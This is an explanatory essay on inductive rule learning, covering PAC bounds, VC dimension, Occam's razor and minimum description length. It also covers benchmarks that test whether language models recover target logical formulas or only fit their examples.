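The kind of example matters as well as the language. Suppose the examples are finite sequences of moments, and the target is "at some moment, p and q both hold". A more general rule is "p holds, then q, then p, and so on for n steps", where consecutive steps may fall on the same moment. If p and q never hold together, each step needs a later moment than the one before, so the rule is false of any sequence with fewer than n moments. So no finite set of examples singles out the target, because the rule agrees with it on all of them when n is greater than the length of the longest example.

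One negative example, an infinite sequence in which p and q alternate, rules out all of these alternatives. Ten Cate and colleagues show that this sequence and one positive example single out the target among formulas built from "at some moment", "and" and "or". Some longer formulas in this language need sequences that continue after an infinite stretch, but if such sequences are allowed, every formula in the language has a finite teaching set.

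Ten Cate and colleagues find that, with ordinary finite sequences as examples, all formulas in a fragment of linear temporal logic (LTL) can have finite teaching sets only if the fragment leaves out "and" or "or", and that even this is not always enough. They propose *schematic examples*, patterns that each stand for a whole family of finite sequences. Two patterns are enough to single out "at some moment, p and q both hold" among all LTL formulas. One is labelled positive and covers every sequence that contains such a moment, and the other is labelled negative and covers all the remaining sequences. But together these patterns label every possible sequence, so giving them to a learner amounts to stating the rule.

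## When does a rule that fits the sample also predict well?

Most learners have only a limited sample of whatever examples happened to turn up, without a teacher to pick them or an endless list that includes every instance. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, set such learners an attainable goal. The learner must, with high probability, find a rule that is nearly always right, even if that rule is not the target. This is called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

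*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the modern definition of PAC learning. A source draws instances independently from a fixed probability distribution, and the target labels them. The learner knows a class that contains the target, but not the target itself or the distribution. As before, the *error* of a rule is its chance of mislabelling a new instance from that source. Given an error limit ε and a failure probability δ, a PAC learner must have probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a rule with error at most ε, for every target in the class and every distribution. In Valiant's original version, the random examples were all positive, the learner could also ask membership queries, and one parameter determined both ε and δ.

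*Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, explains why two limits are needed, using the example of a learner that looks for a conjunction separating lions from other animals. Midget lions may exist but be too rare to appear in the sample. The learner then keeps the condition "is large" and misclassifies those few lions, an error that ε allows for. By bad luck, the sample might also consist entirely of lions that can walk on two legs. The learner would then keep "can walk on two legs" as a condition, which excludes most lions, and δ allows for the chance of such a sample.

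### How many examples are enough

Suppose the class H is finite and the learner returns any rule in H that fits m random examples. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε.

1. A particular bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.
2. The class contains at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H. The probability that at least one of them fits the sample is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, so at most |H|(1 − ε)ᵐ.
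3. Since 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting that equal to δ and solving for m gives the sample size:

m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A sample of this size refutes every bad rule with probability at least 1 − δ, so the learner can pick any rule that remains. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give this proof in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*. The bound for guessing the first concept that fits a random sample had a similar form, but it depended on two numbers that the learner could not know, whereas the learner can calculate m in advance.

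With ten yes/no attributes, there are 1,024 possible objects and 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050 conjunctions, including the empty concept. For an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| What the learner may return | Number of rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One rule, fixed in advance | 1 | 30 |
| Any conjunction | 59,050 | 140 |
| Any concept | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 7,128 |

Thirty examples are enough to test a rule proposed beforehand, but not to justify a rule chosen because it fits those examples. A rule with a 10% error rate has about a 4% chance of fitting all 30 examples. If nearly all the conjunctions had that error rate, we would expect about 2,500 of them to fit by chance.

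For a learner that allows every concept, the bound is 7,128 draws, which is more than the number of objects (1,024). If all objects are equally common, that many draws leave only about one object unseen on average, so the learner has practically memorised the labels and has no basis for predicting those of objects it has not seen.

Even with 100 attributes, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ possible objects, the bound for conjunctions is only 1,129 examples. With ten attributes, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 39 more examples. Improving accuracy takes many more, since reducing the error limit from 10% to 1% multiplies the sample size by ten.

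The learner must fix the class before it sees the sample. If a rule is written afterwards to fit the examples one by one, the relevant class includes every rule that the same procedure could have produced for other samples, not just that rule.

### Classes with infinitely many rules

Blumer and colleagues describe a learner that must work out what "medium build" means from men's heights and weights. The target is a rectangle: a weight from 150 to 185 pounds and a height from 5 feet 4 inches to 6 feet. Since the limits could be any real numbers, the class of rectangles is infinite and the formula above gives no finite answer. Prediction depends instead on the number of ways rectangles can label a given sample, which is always finite.

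A class *shatters* a set of instances if its rules can produce every possible labelling of that set. The *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules of the form "height is between a and b" shatter the pair 160 and 180 cm, because an interval can include both heights, either one or neither. They don't shatter 160, 170 and 180 cm, because any interval that includes 160 and 180 also includes 170. The same problem arises for any three heights, so the VC dimension is 2. For rectangles it is 4. If a class shatters sets of unlimited size, its VC dimension is infinite.

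For a class of VC dimension d, Blumer and colleagues prove that any learner that always returns a fitting rule from the class succeeds with a sample of size

max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

The general formula gives enough examples, but it can give far more than necessary. For rectangles, with 10% error and 95% confidence, it gives 2,248, while a direct argument shows that 176 are enough. Suppose the learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the target and can miss only strips along the target's four sides. If each side has a strip of probability ε/4 and the sample includes an example from each strip, the total error is at most ε.

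Every learner also needs a minimum number of examples. Suppose a source draws from d shattered instances with equal probability. Every labelling of these instances is possible, so by the pairing argument, any prediction for an unseen instance is wrong for half of the labellings that fit the examples seen so far. The learner must therefore see most of the d instances to predict well.

Rare instances also set a minimum on the number of examples needed. Suppose the target is either "red" or "red and large", and the source produces large red objects almost 90% of the time and small red objects otherwise. The chance that 28 examples include no small red object is 5.2%. The learner must then guess between the two targets, and a wrong guess has an error above 10%. Therefore, no learner can guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence from 28 examples.

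Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, combine the two effects. They prove that every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to

(1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε

The upper bound for learners that return a rule fitting the sample has the same form as the lower bound, except for an extra factor of ln(1/ε) in the second term. So a single sample size works for every target and every source exactly when the VC dimension is finite.

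First-order formulas have infinite VC dimension because, in a collection of worlds where no two objects look alike, the case-by-case construction gives a formula for every labelling, however many objects there are. So no sample size can guarantee good prediction for a learner that may return any of these formulas. Limiting their length makes the class finite, and the Occam theorem about short rules builds on this.

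### Predicting well without finding the target

By design, the PAC model does not require the learner to recover the intended rule. Valiant requires teacher and learner to agree on an overwhelming fraction of natural inputs, and considers their behaviour on unnatural inputs irrelevant. He suggests that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. Kearns and colleagues similarly say that their conjunctions for lions are not "Platonic descriptions of categories". This approach is reasonable for recognising lions, but it does not help someone who wants to know which rule produced the labels.

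A PAC guarantee ensures recovery of the intended rule only if ε is smaller than the probability of every instance. If the eight objects of the earlier examples are equally common, each has a probability of 12.5%. A rule with at most 10% error then has no errors, so 64 random examples are enough to recover any of the 28 conjunctions with 95% confidence. If one object has a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula gives about 6,330 examples, and if it has a probability of zero, no number of examples is enough.

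A learner can also predict well with a rule of a different form from the target. A rule in *disjunctive normal form*, or DNF, joins conjunctions, called terms, with "or", and a 3-term DNF has at most three terms. With 100 attributes there are about 3³⁰⁰ such rules, so by the counting bound 3,326 examples are enough for 10% error with 95% confidence. But the learner must still find a 3-term DNF that fits the examples. Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that this is NP-hard, even with only two terms.

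Servedio explains the case of three terms through a colouring problem. We are given points with lines between some of them, and must decide whether we can colour each point with one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. To turn this into a learning problem, we make one attribute for each point.

- For each point, there is a positive example that has every attribute except that point's.
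- For each line, there is a negative example that lacks only the attributes of the line's two endpoints.

If a valid colouring exists, we can write one term per colour that requires the attribute of every point not of that colour. The positive example for a point satisfies the term for the point's own colour, because that term does not require the one attribute the example lacks. A negative example could satisfy a term only if both endpoints of its line had the same colour, which a valid colouring does not allow. The three terms therefore fit all the examples. Conversely, any 3-term DNF that fits the examples gives a valid colouring.

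A fast PAC learner that returned 3-term DNFs would solve this problem. We could give it examples drawn uniformly from the list above and set ε below the probability of each one, so that any rule with error at most ε would have to fit them all. Therefore, no such learner exists unless fast randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The learner can avoid the difficulty by writing its rule differently. For example, "red, or else small and round" is equivalent to

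(red or small) and (red or round)

Multiplying out any 3-term DNF in this way gives a *3-CNF*, a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins at most three conditions with "or". The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes those that a positive example fails, just as Find-S drops conditions. This takes polynomial time and always gives a rule that fits. Pitt and Valiant explain that requiring the learner to write the rule as three terms can make the task intractable even when the learner could detect the pattern.

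The larger class needs more data. With 100 attributes, there are 1,313,600 possible clauses, and the counting bound rises from 3,326 examples to about 9.1 million. Even when the target has only three terms, the 3-CNF learner may return a rule that has a small error but can't be written as a DNF with three terms. For example, "(red or large) and (round or heavy)" is a 3-CNF, but as a DNF it needs four terms: "red and round", "red and heavy", "large and round", and "large and heavy".

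### When the source changes

The PAC guarantee holds for any source of instances, provided the learner's sample and the instances it later classifies come from the same source. Servedio compares a learner in a new environment to an animal that has learned in the savannah which plants are good to eat and then finds itself in a rain forest. Kearns and colleagues note that "has claws" might be enough to tell lions from other animals in a circus but would fail in the wild.

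A rule's error can go from small to very large if the mix of objects changes. An object is *matched* if it is both red and large, or neither red nor large. If the target is "large" and the learner returns "matched", the two rules disagree on exactly the objects that are not red, so the error of "matched" is the proportion of objects that are not red.

| Source | Red objects | Error of "matched" |
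|---|---|---|
| Training | 99% | 1% |
| All eight objects equally common | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly objects that are not red | 10% | 90% |

A sample of 100 examples from the training source has a 37% chance of containing only red objects, and then both rules fit it. More examples from that source would probably reveal the mistake eventually, but a learner satisfied with 1% error has no reason to collect them. Trained networks with similar test scores can differ on new inputs in the same way.

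We can bound the increase in error if we know how much the source may change. If no instance becomes more than r times as common as in training, the error grows by at most a factor of r. In the last row of the table, objects that are not red are 90 times as common as in training, and the error is 90 times as large.

Some learning algorithms take advantage of a known source. If all combinations of attributes are equally common, a term with 20 conditions is true less than once in a million draws, so a learner can ignore it. Servedio's algorithm uses this to learn DNF rules much faster than any known method that works for every source. But if the source were one where those 20 conditions usually held together, a rule that omits the term could be wrong most of the time.

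### When the labels contain mistakes

With noisy labels, the target itself may not fit the sample. The learner can instead use empirical risk minimisation, which picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Suppose random mistakes reverse each label with probability η < 1/2. A rule with error *e* then disagrees with a proportion η + (1 − 2η)*e* of the labels on average. If η is 20%, the target disagrees with 20% of the labels on average, and a rule with 10% error disagrees with 26%. The target still does best on average, but telling 20% from 26% takes more examples than finding a single disagreement, which would be enough to reject a rule if the labels were noise-free.

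The same method works when no rule in the class is exactly right. The aim in this *agnostic* setting is an error at most ε above that of the best rule in the class. The standard bound on the number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For conjunctions of ten attributes, it rises from 140 to about 2,940. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) show that part of this increase is unavoidable, since learners generally need far more examples when even the best rule makes errors.

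Noise can also make the computation harder. Servedio reports that efficient methods exist for many classes when the mistakes are random, because the learner can estimate overall frequencies instead of relying on single examples. An exception is rules of the form "an odd number of these attributes". Without noise, a learner can find the right attributes by solving linear equations, but nobody knows an efficient method when some of the labels are wrong. For most classes, if an adversary can replace more than about 17% of the examples, no amount of data or computing time will let a learner guarantee an error below 10%.

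## Does choosing the simplest rule that fits recover the target?

There are too many first-order formulas for any sample size to guarantee good prediction, but only a limited number of them are short, so a learner that prefers short formulas can still have that guarantee. This preference for simple explanations is an old principle called Occam's razor, and Blumer and colleagues (1987), in *Occam's razor*, proved a theorem that connects it with PAC learning.

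### Why a short rule is unlikely to fit by luck

To measure the length of a rule, we can write it in zeros and ones. Suppose formulas use 16 symbols (logical signs, variables and the predicates P, Q, R and S), at four bits each. If each connective comes before the parts it joins, we need no brackets, and ∀y (R(x, y) → ∃z S(y, z)) becomes

∀ y → R x y ∃ z S y z

This has 11 symbols, or 44 bits. No complete formula in this notation is the beginning of another. In any code with this property, at most 2ᵏ rules are k bits or shorter. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also uses this bound.

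A rule that mislabels 10% of instances fits 400 random examples with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. At most 2⁴⁴ rules, or about 1.8 × 10¹³, are 44 bits or shorter. The chance that at least one rule this short with that error rate fits all 400 examples is therefore less than one in 100,000.

The learner does not have to fix a maximum length in advance. We can divide the failure probability δ among the rules, so that a rule h with |h| bits gets a share of δ/2^|h|. These shares add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits m random examples then has an error of at most

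(|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the error rate for the 44-bit formula is 0.034. Suppose each example is an object in its own ten-object world, and half of the examples are positive. A case-by-case formula would list 220 facts for each of the 500 positive examples, or 110,000 in total. Even at one bit per fact, the bound would be 76, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

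The 1987 theorem does not require the very shortest rule. Kearns and Vazirani (1994), in *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook, state it for learners that always return a fitting rule of at most (ns)^α m^β bits. Here n is the size of an instance, s is the length of the target's shortest description, and α ≥ 0 and β < 1 are constants. Because β is less than 1, the rule grows more slowly than the sample, so it compresses the labels. A table of all the examples grows in proportion to m and does not qualify. For some constant a, such a learner predicts well after

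m ≥ a [ (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + ((ns)^α / ε)^(1/(1−β)) ]

examples. If it also runs in polynomial time, it is an efficient PAC learner. As β approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1 − β) grows without limit, and the guarantee disappears.

Kearns and Vazirani apply the theorem to conjunctions with few conditions. Suppose there are 100 attributes and the target has two conditions. The learner first finds every condition that all the positive examples meet. It then repeatedly picks whichever of these excludes the most remaining negative examples. Each negative example fails at least one of the target's two conditions, so some condition excludes at least half of those that remain, and nine picks are enough to exclude up to 511 negatives. There are about 10¹⁵ conjunctions with at most nine conditions. The counting formula then gives 376 examples for 10% error with 95% confidence, compared with 1,129 for conjunctions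 of any length.

### Short rules are scarce, which does not make them true

The proof depends only on how many rules the learner might return. Shalizi illustrates this in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) by numbering all possible rules and letting the learner use only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no greater than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, there are 168 such rules. The probability that any rule on this list with an error rate above 1% fits every example is at most 168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If a rule on the list fits, we can therefore trust its predictions, even though it is probably enormously long.

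But such a list is unlikely to contain a rule that fits. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argued in 2020 that an "Anti-Occam" learner, which considers only the most complex rules, would need no more examples than one that considers the simplest. In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025), Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex rules, because descriptions can be arbitrarily long. A learner that starts with short rules can also raise its length limit step by step until its rules include the target, without knowing anything else about the target. They consider this a practical advantage, but agree with Herrmann that it gives no reason to believe simple rules are true, and quote Judea Pearl's 1978 statement that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

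*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) finds a justification for preferring simple hypothesis classes, rather than simple individual rules. A class with a smaller VC dimension has better guarantees, so the learner should use the smallest class its prior knowledge allows. If the class is too small, even its best rule may predict badly. A follow-up, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor: Regularization* (2026), extends the argument to methods that accept a worse fit to get a simpler rule.

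The shortest rule that fits is certain to be the target only when the examples have refuted every other rule of the same length or shorter. There are finitely many of these, so a finite sample can refute them all. Always guessing the shortest fitting rule is Gold's method with the rules listed in order of length, and with an informant it eventually reaches every target that the language can express. Before then, if the target is complicated and a simpler rule happens to fit, the method guesses a simpler rule instead.

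People seem to make this kind of mistake too. When people infer a wrong rule, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represents it as a program made by editing the program for the target rule. The fitted model predicts that these edited programs are 5.8% shorter than a target program of seven lines, and 15.7% shorter than one of 28 lines. The editing procedure tends to shorten programs, but the analysis suggests that the wrong rules are often simpler even after allowing for this.

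### The shortest rule depends on the language

Which of two rules is shorter can depend on the basic predicates, as with green and grue, or "large" and "matched".

| Rule | In terms of red, large and round | In terms of red, matched and round |
|---|---|---|
| Large | large | (red and matched) or (not red and not matched) |
| Matched | (red and large) or (not red and not large) | matched |

Each rule has one condition in one language and four in the other. So when both rules fit the examples, a learner that prefers fewer conditions picks "large" in one language and "matched" in the other.

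One response is to measure length in a general-purpose programming language. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that the best model of some data is the shortest program that prints them. According to the *invariance theorem*, the length of the shortest program for any output differs between two such languages by at most a constant that does not depend on the output. For example, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) notes that any LISP program becomes a Python program if we put a LISP interpreter written in Python in front of it, so the shortest Python program is longer than the shortest LISP program by at most the length of the interpreter. In the related Solomonoff–Levin prior, a program of k bits has weight 2⁻ᵏ, so a change of language multiplies the weight of any output by at most a constant factor, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains.

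The constant can be large. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov, who expected reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. An extra 300 bits raises the error bound above by 21 percentage points with 1,000 examples, but by only 0.2 points with 100,000. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant has no upper limit across languages and matters greatly for short strings.

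We can even design a general-purpose language to make any rule we choose the shortest. Let the one-bit program 1 mean "matched", which makes it the simplest rule, and let 0 followed by a Python program mean whatever that program means in Python. This language can do everything Python can, though each Python program becomes one bit longer, and the invariance theorem still applies to it.

More data do not help if the competing rules agree on every example, as "large" and "matched" do on red objects. Grünwald says in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that Solomonoff's idea is not practical because it depends on syntax when samples are small and because no program can find the shortest program for every set of data.

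The *minimum description length* (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses more limited languages in which the learner can compute lengths. In its simplest form, the learner picks the rule H that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help. For labels, this second part can be a list of the rule's mistakes. It takes about 17.3 bits to specify which three of 100 labels a rule gets wrong, since there are 161,700 possibilities. At four bits a symbol, a formula that fits all 100 labels therefore wins only if it has at most four more symbols. This allows for errors in the labels, but Grünwald warns that the result may still be arbitrary, because a rule can be short in one code and very long in another. Later versions of MDL avoid describing the rule separately.

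### Finding the smallest automaton

Even when the learner can compute the length of every rule, finding the shortest one that fits may take too long. Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest finite automaton consistent with a sample is NP-hard. Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin had shown that the problem is easy if the sample includes labels for every string up to some length. But Angluin proved in 1978 that it becomes NP-hard if even a small fraction of those labels is missing.

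Finding a nearly smallest automaton can be just as hard as finding the smallest. Pitt and Warmuth, in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (1993), showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a consistent automaton with fewer than optᵏ states, where opt is the smallest possible number of states and k is any constant. This remains true if the algorithm may output a regular expression or a grammar.

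Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai (2014), in *Pre-Reduction Graph Products*, strengthened the result by showing that it is hard to guarantee an automaton within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε > 0, where n is the sample size. This bound is nearly as strong as possible, because an automaton that stores the sample has roughly n states.

By the Occam theorem, automata would be PAC-learnable if there were an efficient way to find ones only polynomially larger than the smallest. Pitt and Warmuth ruled out this approach, but noted that a learner might still predict well with a very large automaton. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved stronger results against learning automata, under cryptographic assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring certain numbers. L* avoids these obstacles because it chooses which strings to ask about.

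### Positive examples that favour narrow rules

A Bayesian learner gives each rule a prior probability, multiplies it by the *likelihood* (the probability of the examples if the rule is true), and rescales the results to sum to one. If the instances are chosen without regard to the target and the labels contain no mistakes, every rule that fits has the same likelihood. The examples then eliminate rules but do not change the relative probabilities of those that remain. With a prior of 2^(−|h|), where |h| is the length of rule h, the most probable rule is the shortest that fits.

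The likelihoods differ if the examples are random members of the target itself. When a rule covers |h| instances and each is equally likely to be drawn, n examples that fit it have a likelihood of

1 / |h|ⁿ

so narrower rules gain on broader ones with every example. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, calls this the *size principle*. He tested it with a game in which eight people saw random positive examples of a concept about the numbers from 1 to 100, and then rated how likely 30 other numbers were to belong to it.

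When the only example was 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 somewhat higher than 9, and 17 somewhat higher than 87. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. The table shows the likelihood of several rules relative to "even numbers".

| Rule | Numbers covered | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
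| Even numbers | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Powers of two, from 2 to 64 | 6 | 8.3 | 4,823 |
| The same powers of two, except 32 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | 12.5 | 24,414 |

The size principle by itself favours the rule that just lists the examples, so the preference for "powers of two" must come from the prior. Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses, each a familiar mathematical property or an interval such as "from 16 to 23". It leaves out the last two rules in the table. "Even numbers" and "powers of two" have the same prior probability, so after four examples the odds are 4,823 to 1 in favour of "powers of two".

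To predict whether a new number belongs, the model averages over all hypotheses, weighting each by its probability. Its predictions accounted for 91% of the variance in people's ratings, compared with 74% for a version without the size principle and 47% for one that used only the narrowest hypothesis.

The size principle partly makes up for a lack of negative examples. Positive examples of the powers of two never rule out "even numbers", but four even numbers drawn at random would all be powers of two only about one time in 5,000. This reasoning requires examples drawn from the target. Wason's students chose their own triples, so a "yes" gave no support to a narrower rule such as "increasing intervals of two". The principle also has no role in Batzoglou's worlds, where every object is labeled positive or negative.

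Tenenbaum wrote his hypotheses by hand, which is impractical when the learner may consider any rule. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses a language model to generate a small pool of rules, each written in English and in Python, and then reweights them by how well they explain the observations. The pool can include rules that no programmer thought of, but it depends on what the language model tends to generate.

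### Do language models prefer simple explanations?

*Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether language models find the simplest explanation of a set of facts. Each problem describes a fictional hierarchy of kinds, such as "each sorple is a dropant" and "dropants are gompers", along with some of their members and properties. It leaves out some facts and gives observations that follow from them. In one problem, David and Brian are sorples, Angela is a gomper, and all three are rainy. The reference answer is "every gomper is rainy". A model gave both this rule and "every dropant is rainy", which is unnecessary because all dropants are gompers.

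Sun and Saparov scored the answers in three ways:

- *Weak accuracy* counts answers that explain all the observations.
- *Strong accuracy* counts answers that exactly match the reference.
- *Quality* is the average number of times each hypothesis helps to explain an observation, divided by the same average for the reference answer. An answer that fails to explain everything scores zero.

For example, one reference answer has three hypotheses, each used three times. A longer answer has five hypotheses, used three, three, two, one and one times, which is an average of two. Its quality is therefore 2/3, although it explains every observation.

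The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with 100 problems in each setting. With one hidden fact and the simplest hierarchy, every model scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, adding one level to the hierarchy reduced accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. With four levels, every model explained all the observations in at least 20% of problems, but strong accuracy and quality were very low. The most common error at every level was adding unnecessary hypotheses. Giving the models eight worked examples as deep as the test problems improved strong accuracy and quality on the deeper hierarchies, while simpler examples made no significant difference.

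The gap between weak and strong accuracy is better evidence that models lack a preference for simplicity than the fall in accuracy, which is not enough by itself because weak accuracy fell too. An answer that explains too little is a different failure from one that is too long. Sun and Saparov chose the hidden facts to be the unique shortest explanation, so the simplest answer is always the target in these problems. In a validation study, the quality score picked the same answer as human judges in 79% of cases, compared with 51% for a measure based on length. The judges had instructions to choose concise answers, so this result supports the score more as a measure of conciseness than of truth.

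All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, but Batzoglou found that newer ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sometimes return formulas that fit the examples and are much longer than the reference. When several systems fitted the same problem, the shortest formula was right on new worlds 86.9% of the time and the longest 12.5%.

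## When a language model states a rule, is it the target or only a fit?

When a language model answers with a formula, we can test the formula on held-out worlds, which were not among the model's examples. If it mislabels any of them, it is not the target. A formula that labels them all correctly may still differ from the target on other worlds, so the share of formulas that pass this test is an upper limit on the share that recover the target.

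Batzoglou gave the INDUCTION benchmark to 14 language models and then tested whether the formulas that fit the given worlds also fit new ones. The best model found a fitting formula for about half of the problems in the main task.

### How INDUCTION builds a problem

The generator picks a reference formula from a library of about 200 templates and uses it to label the objects in random worlds. Most references nest one quantifier inside another, for example

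∀y (¬S(x, y) ∨ ∃z (S(y, z) ∧ Q(z)))

which means that everything x bears S to itself bears S to an object with Q. Batzoglou measures a formula's length by counting the nodes of its syntax tree, one for each quantifier, connective, predicate and variable. This formula has 15.

The benchmark has three kinds of problem:

- *Full observation* (375 problems). The model sees every fact in every world, and its formula must give every object the right label.
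- *Contrastive induction* (200 problems). The formula must match all the labels in seven or eight YES worlds. There are also two or three NO worlds, and in each of these it must disagree with at least one label.
- *Existential completion* (200 problems). The generator hides a fifth of the facts about R, and in the easier problems a fifth of those about S too. The formula passes if, for each of three worlds, some way of filling in the hidden facts makes it match the labels.

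Under full observation, each new world must rule out a surviving rival formula. The generator also discards a problem if a formula without quantifiers, or just part of the reference formula, fits every world. The easiest problems have four worlds of five to seven objects, and the hardest have ten worlds of eight to twelve.

In a NO world, a rule passes only if it disagrees with the labels on at least one object. Suppose the reference is "x has P and bears R to something", and every object with P in the YES worlds happens to bear R to something. The simpler rule "x has P" then fits the YES worlds too. To rule it out, the generator builds a NO world that includes an object with P that bears R to nothing, and labels this world by the simpler rule. "x has P" fails because it matches every label, while the reference passes because it disagrees about that one object.

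### Fully observed worlds

The table shows how often six of the models passed. The second column counts only fitting formulas that are at most 25 nodes longer than the reference.

| Model | Full observation | Full observation, at most 25 nodes over | Contrastive | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 50.7% | 46.7% | 78.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 19.5% | 82.5% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5% | 32.0% | 79.0% | 93.5% |
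| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4% | 33.9% | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 18.9% | 79.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Grok 4 scored highest on fully observed worlds even though it returned no usable formula for about one problem in ten. It solved every problem in the easiest group, where the reference formula has no nested quantifiers, but only 16% of those in the hardest group.

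To test whether the fitting formulas had captured the reference, Batzoglou generated five more worlds for each problem and counted those in which a formula labelled every object correctly.

| Model | Formulas at most one node longer than the reference | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
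| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8% | 20.6% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 fitted almost the same share of problems, but GPT-5.4 did so with a formula about as long as the reference, or shorter, on 25.3% of them, compared with 12.0% for GPT-5.2. With the held-out rates weighted accordingly, GPT-5.4's fitting formulas were right in roughly 64% of new worlds and GPT-5.2's in roughly 36%, a difference that the fit scores alone don't show.

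In one problem, GPT-5.4 returned exactly the reference, the 15-node formula above, while GPT-5.2 fitted the same worlds with a 70-node formula. In another, GPT-5.2 used 370 nodes where the reference had 15. These long formulas resemble the case-by-case formulas that exist for almost any sample, but their cases pick out worlds by some feature rather than by a complete description, then apply a rule that happens to work there. One contrastive answer from GPT-5.2, with 539 nodes against the reference's 16, has a case that applies only in worlds where exactly one object has Q. A new world can share that feature but have quite different labels.

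The gap between 86.9% and 12.5% given in the previous section comes from formulas that fitted the same problem, so it doesn't arise just because hard problems produce both long formulas and failures. Batzoglou also left out any answer identical to the reference. The compact formula did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%.

Sun and Saparov have since extended their tests on fictional hierarchies to seven models, including GPT-5.4, and still find that the models explain every observation more often than they give the simplest explanation.

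### When passing requires less

Models score much higher on contrastive problems than on full-observation ones, but their formulas are usually wrong about new worlds. GPT-5.2 passed 82.5% of the contrastive problems. Its passing formulas matched only 7.2% of new YES worlds when they were about as long as the reference or shorter, and 2.3% when they were longer. The highest match rate for any model in this comparison was 16.7%, for DeepSeek V4 Pro's formulas in the shorter group.

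A NO world carries very little information. Eight objects can be labeled in 256 ways, and a formula fits a NO world of that size if it produces any of the 255 labelings other than the one shown, whereas it fits a YES world only if it produces the exact labeling shown. The generator also chooses the YES worlds so that two to four rival formulas fit all of them, which tends to make them easy for other simple formulas to fit as well.

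In one problem, the reference formula was "x bears R to something that bears S to an object with both P and Q". Gemini 3.5 Flash left out Q and still passed, with a formula three nodes shorter than the reference. A preference for short formulas would not have helped here, because the shorter formula was also consistent with the worlds.

When some facts are hidden, a formula can rely on a different convenient way of filling them in for each world. GPT-5.4 passed 93.5% of these problems, but only 64.0% with a formula at most 25 nodes longer than the reference. On the harder problems, those rates fell to 87.5% and 28.7%. A general-purpose logic solver passed all 200.

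When models fail these problems outright, they often replace "every" with "some". Among the hidden-fact problems whose reference contains "for every", GPT-5.2 gave 74 answers that were wrong or more than 25 nodes too long. In 81% of these, it used only "there is", replacing a condition on every object that x bears S to with a condition on at least one such object, or with several conditions of that kind.

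### More search finds more fits than targets

Newer models fit far more of the fully observed problems. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) tested models available by August 2026 on 64 problems chosen for difficulty, and paired each model with a program that improves its formulas. The program checks a proposed formula against every labelled object. If it finds errors, it tries small repairs, such as adding a condition that excludes the objects wrongly included. It keeps the best formula so far and shows it to the model with its remaining errors, for up to six rounds. After the last round, it shortens any fitting formula as far as it can without changing a label in the given worlds.

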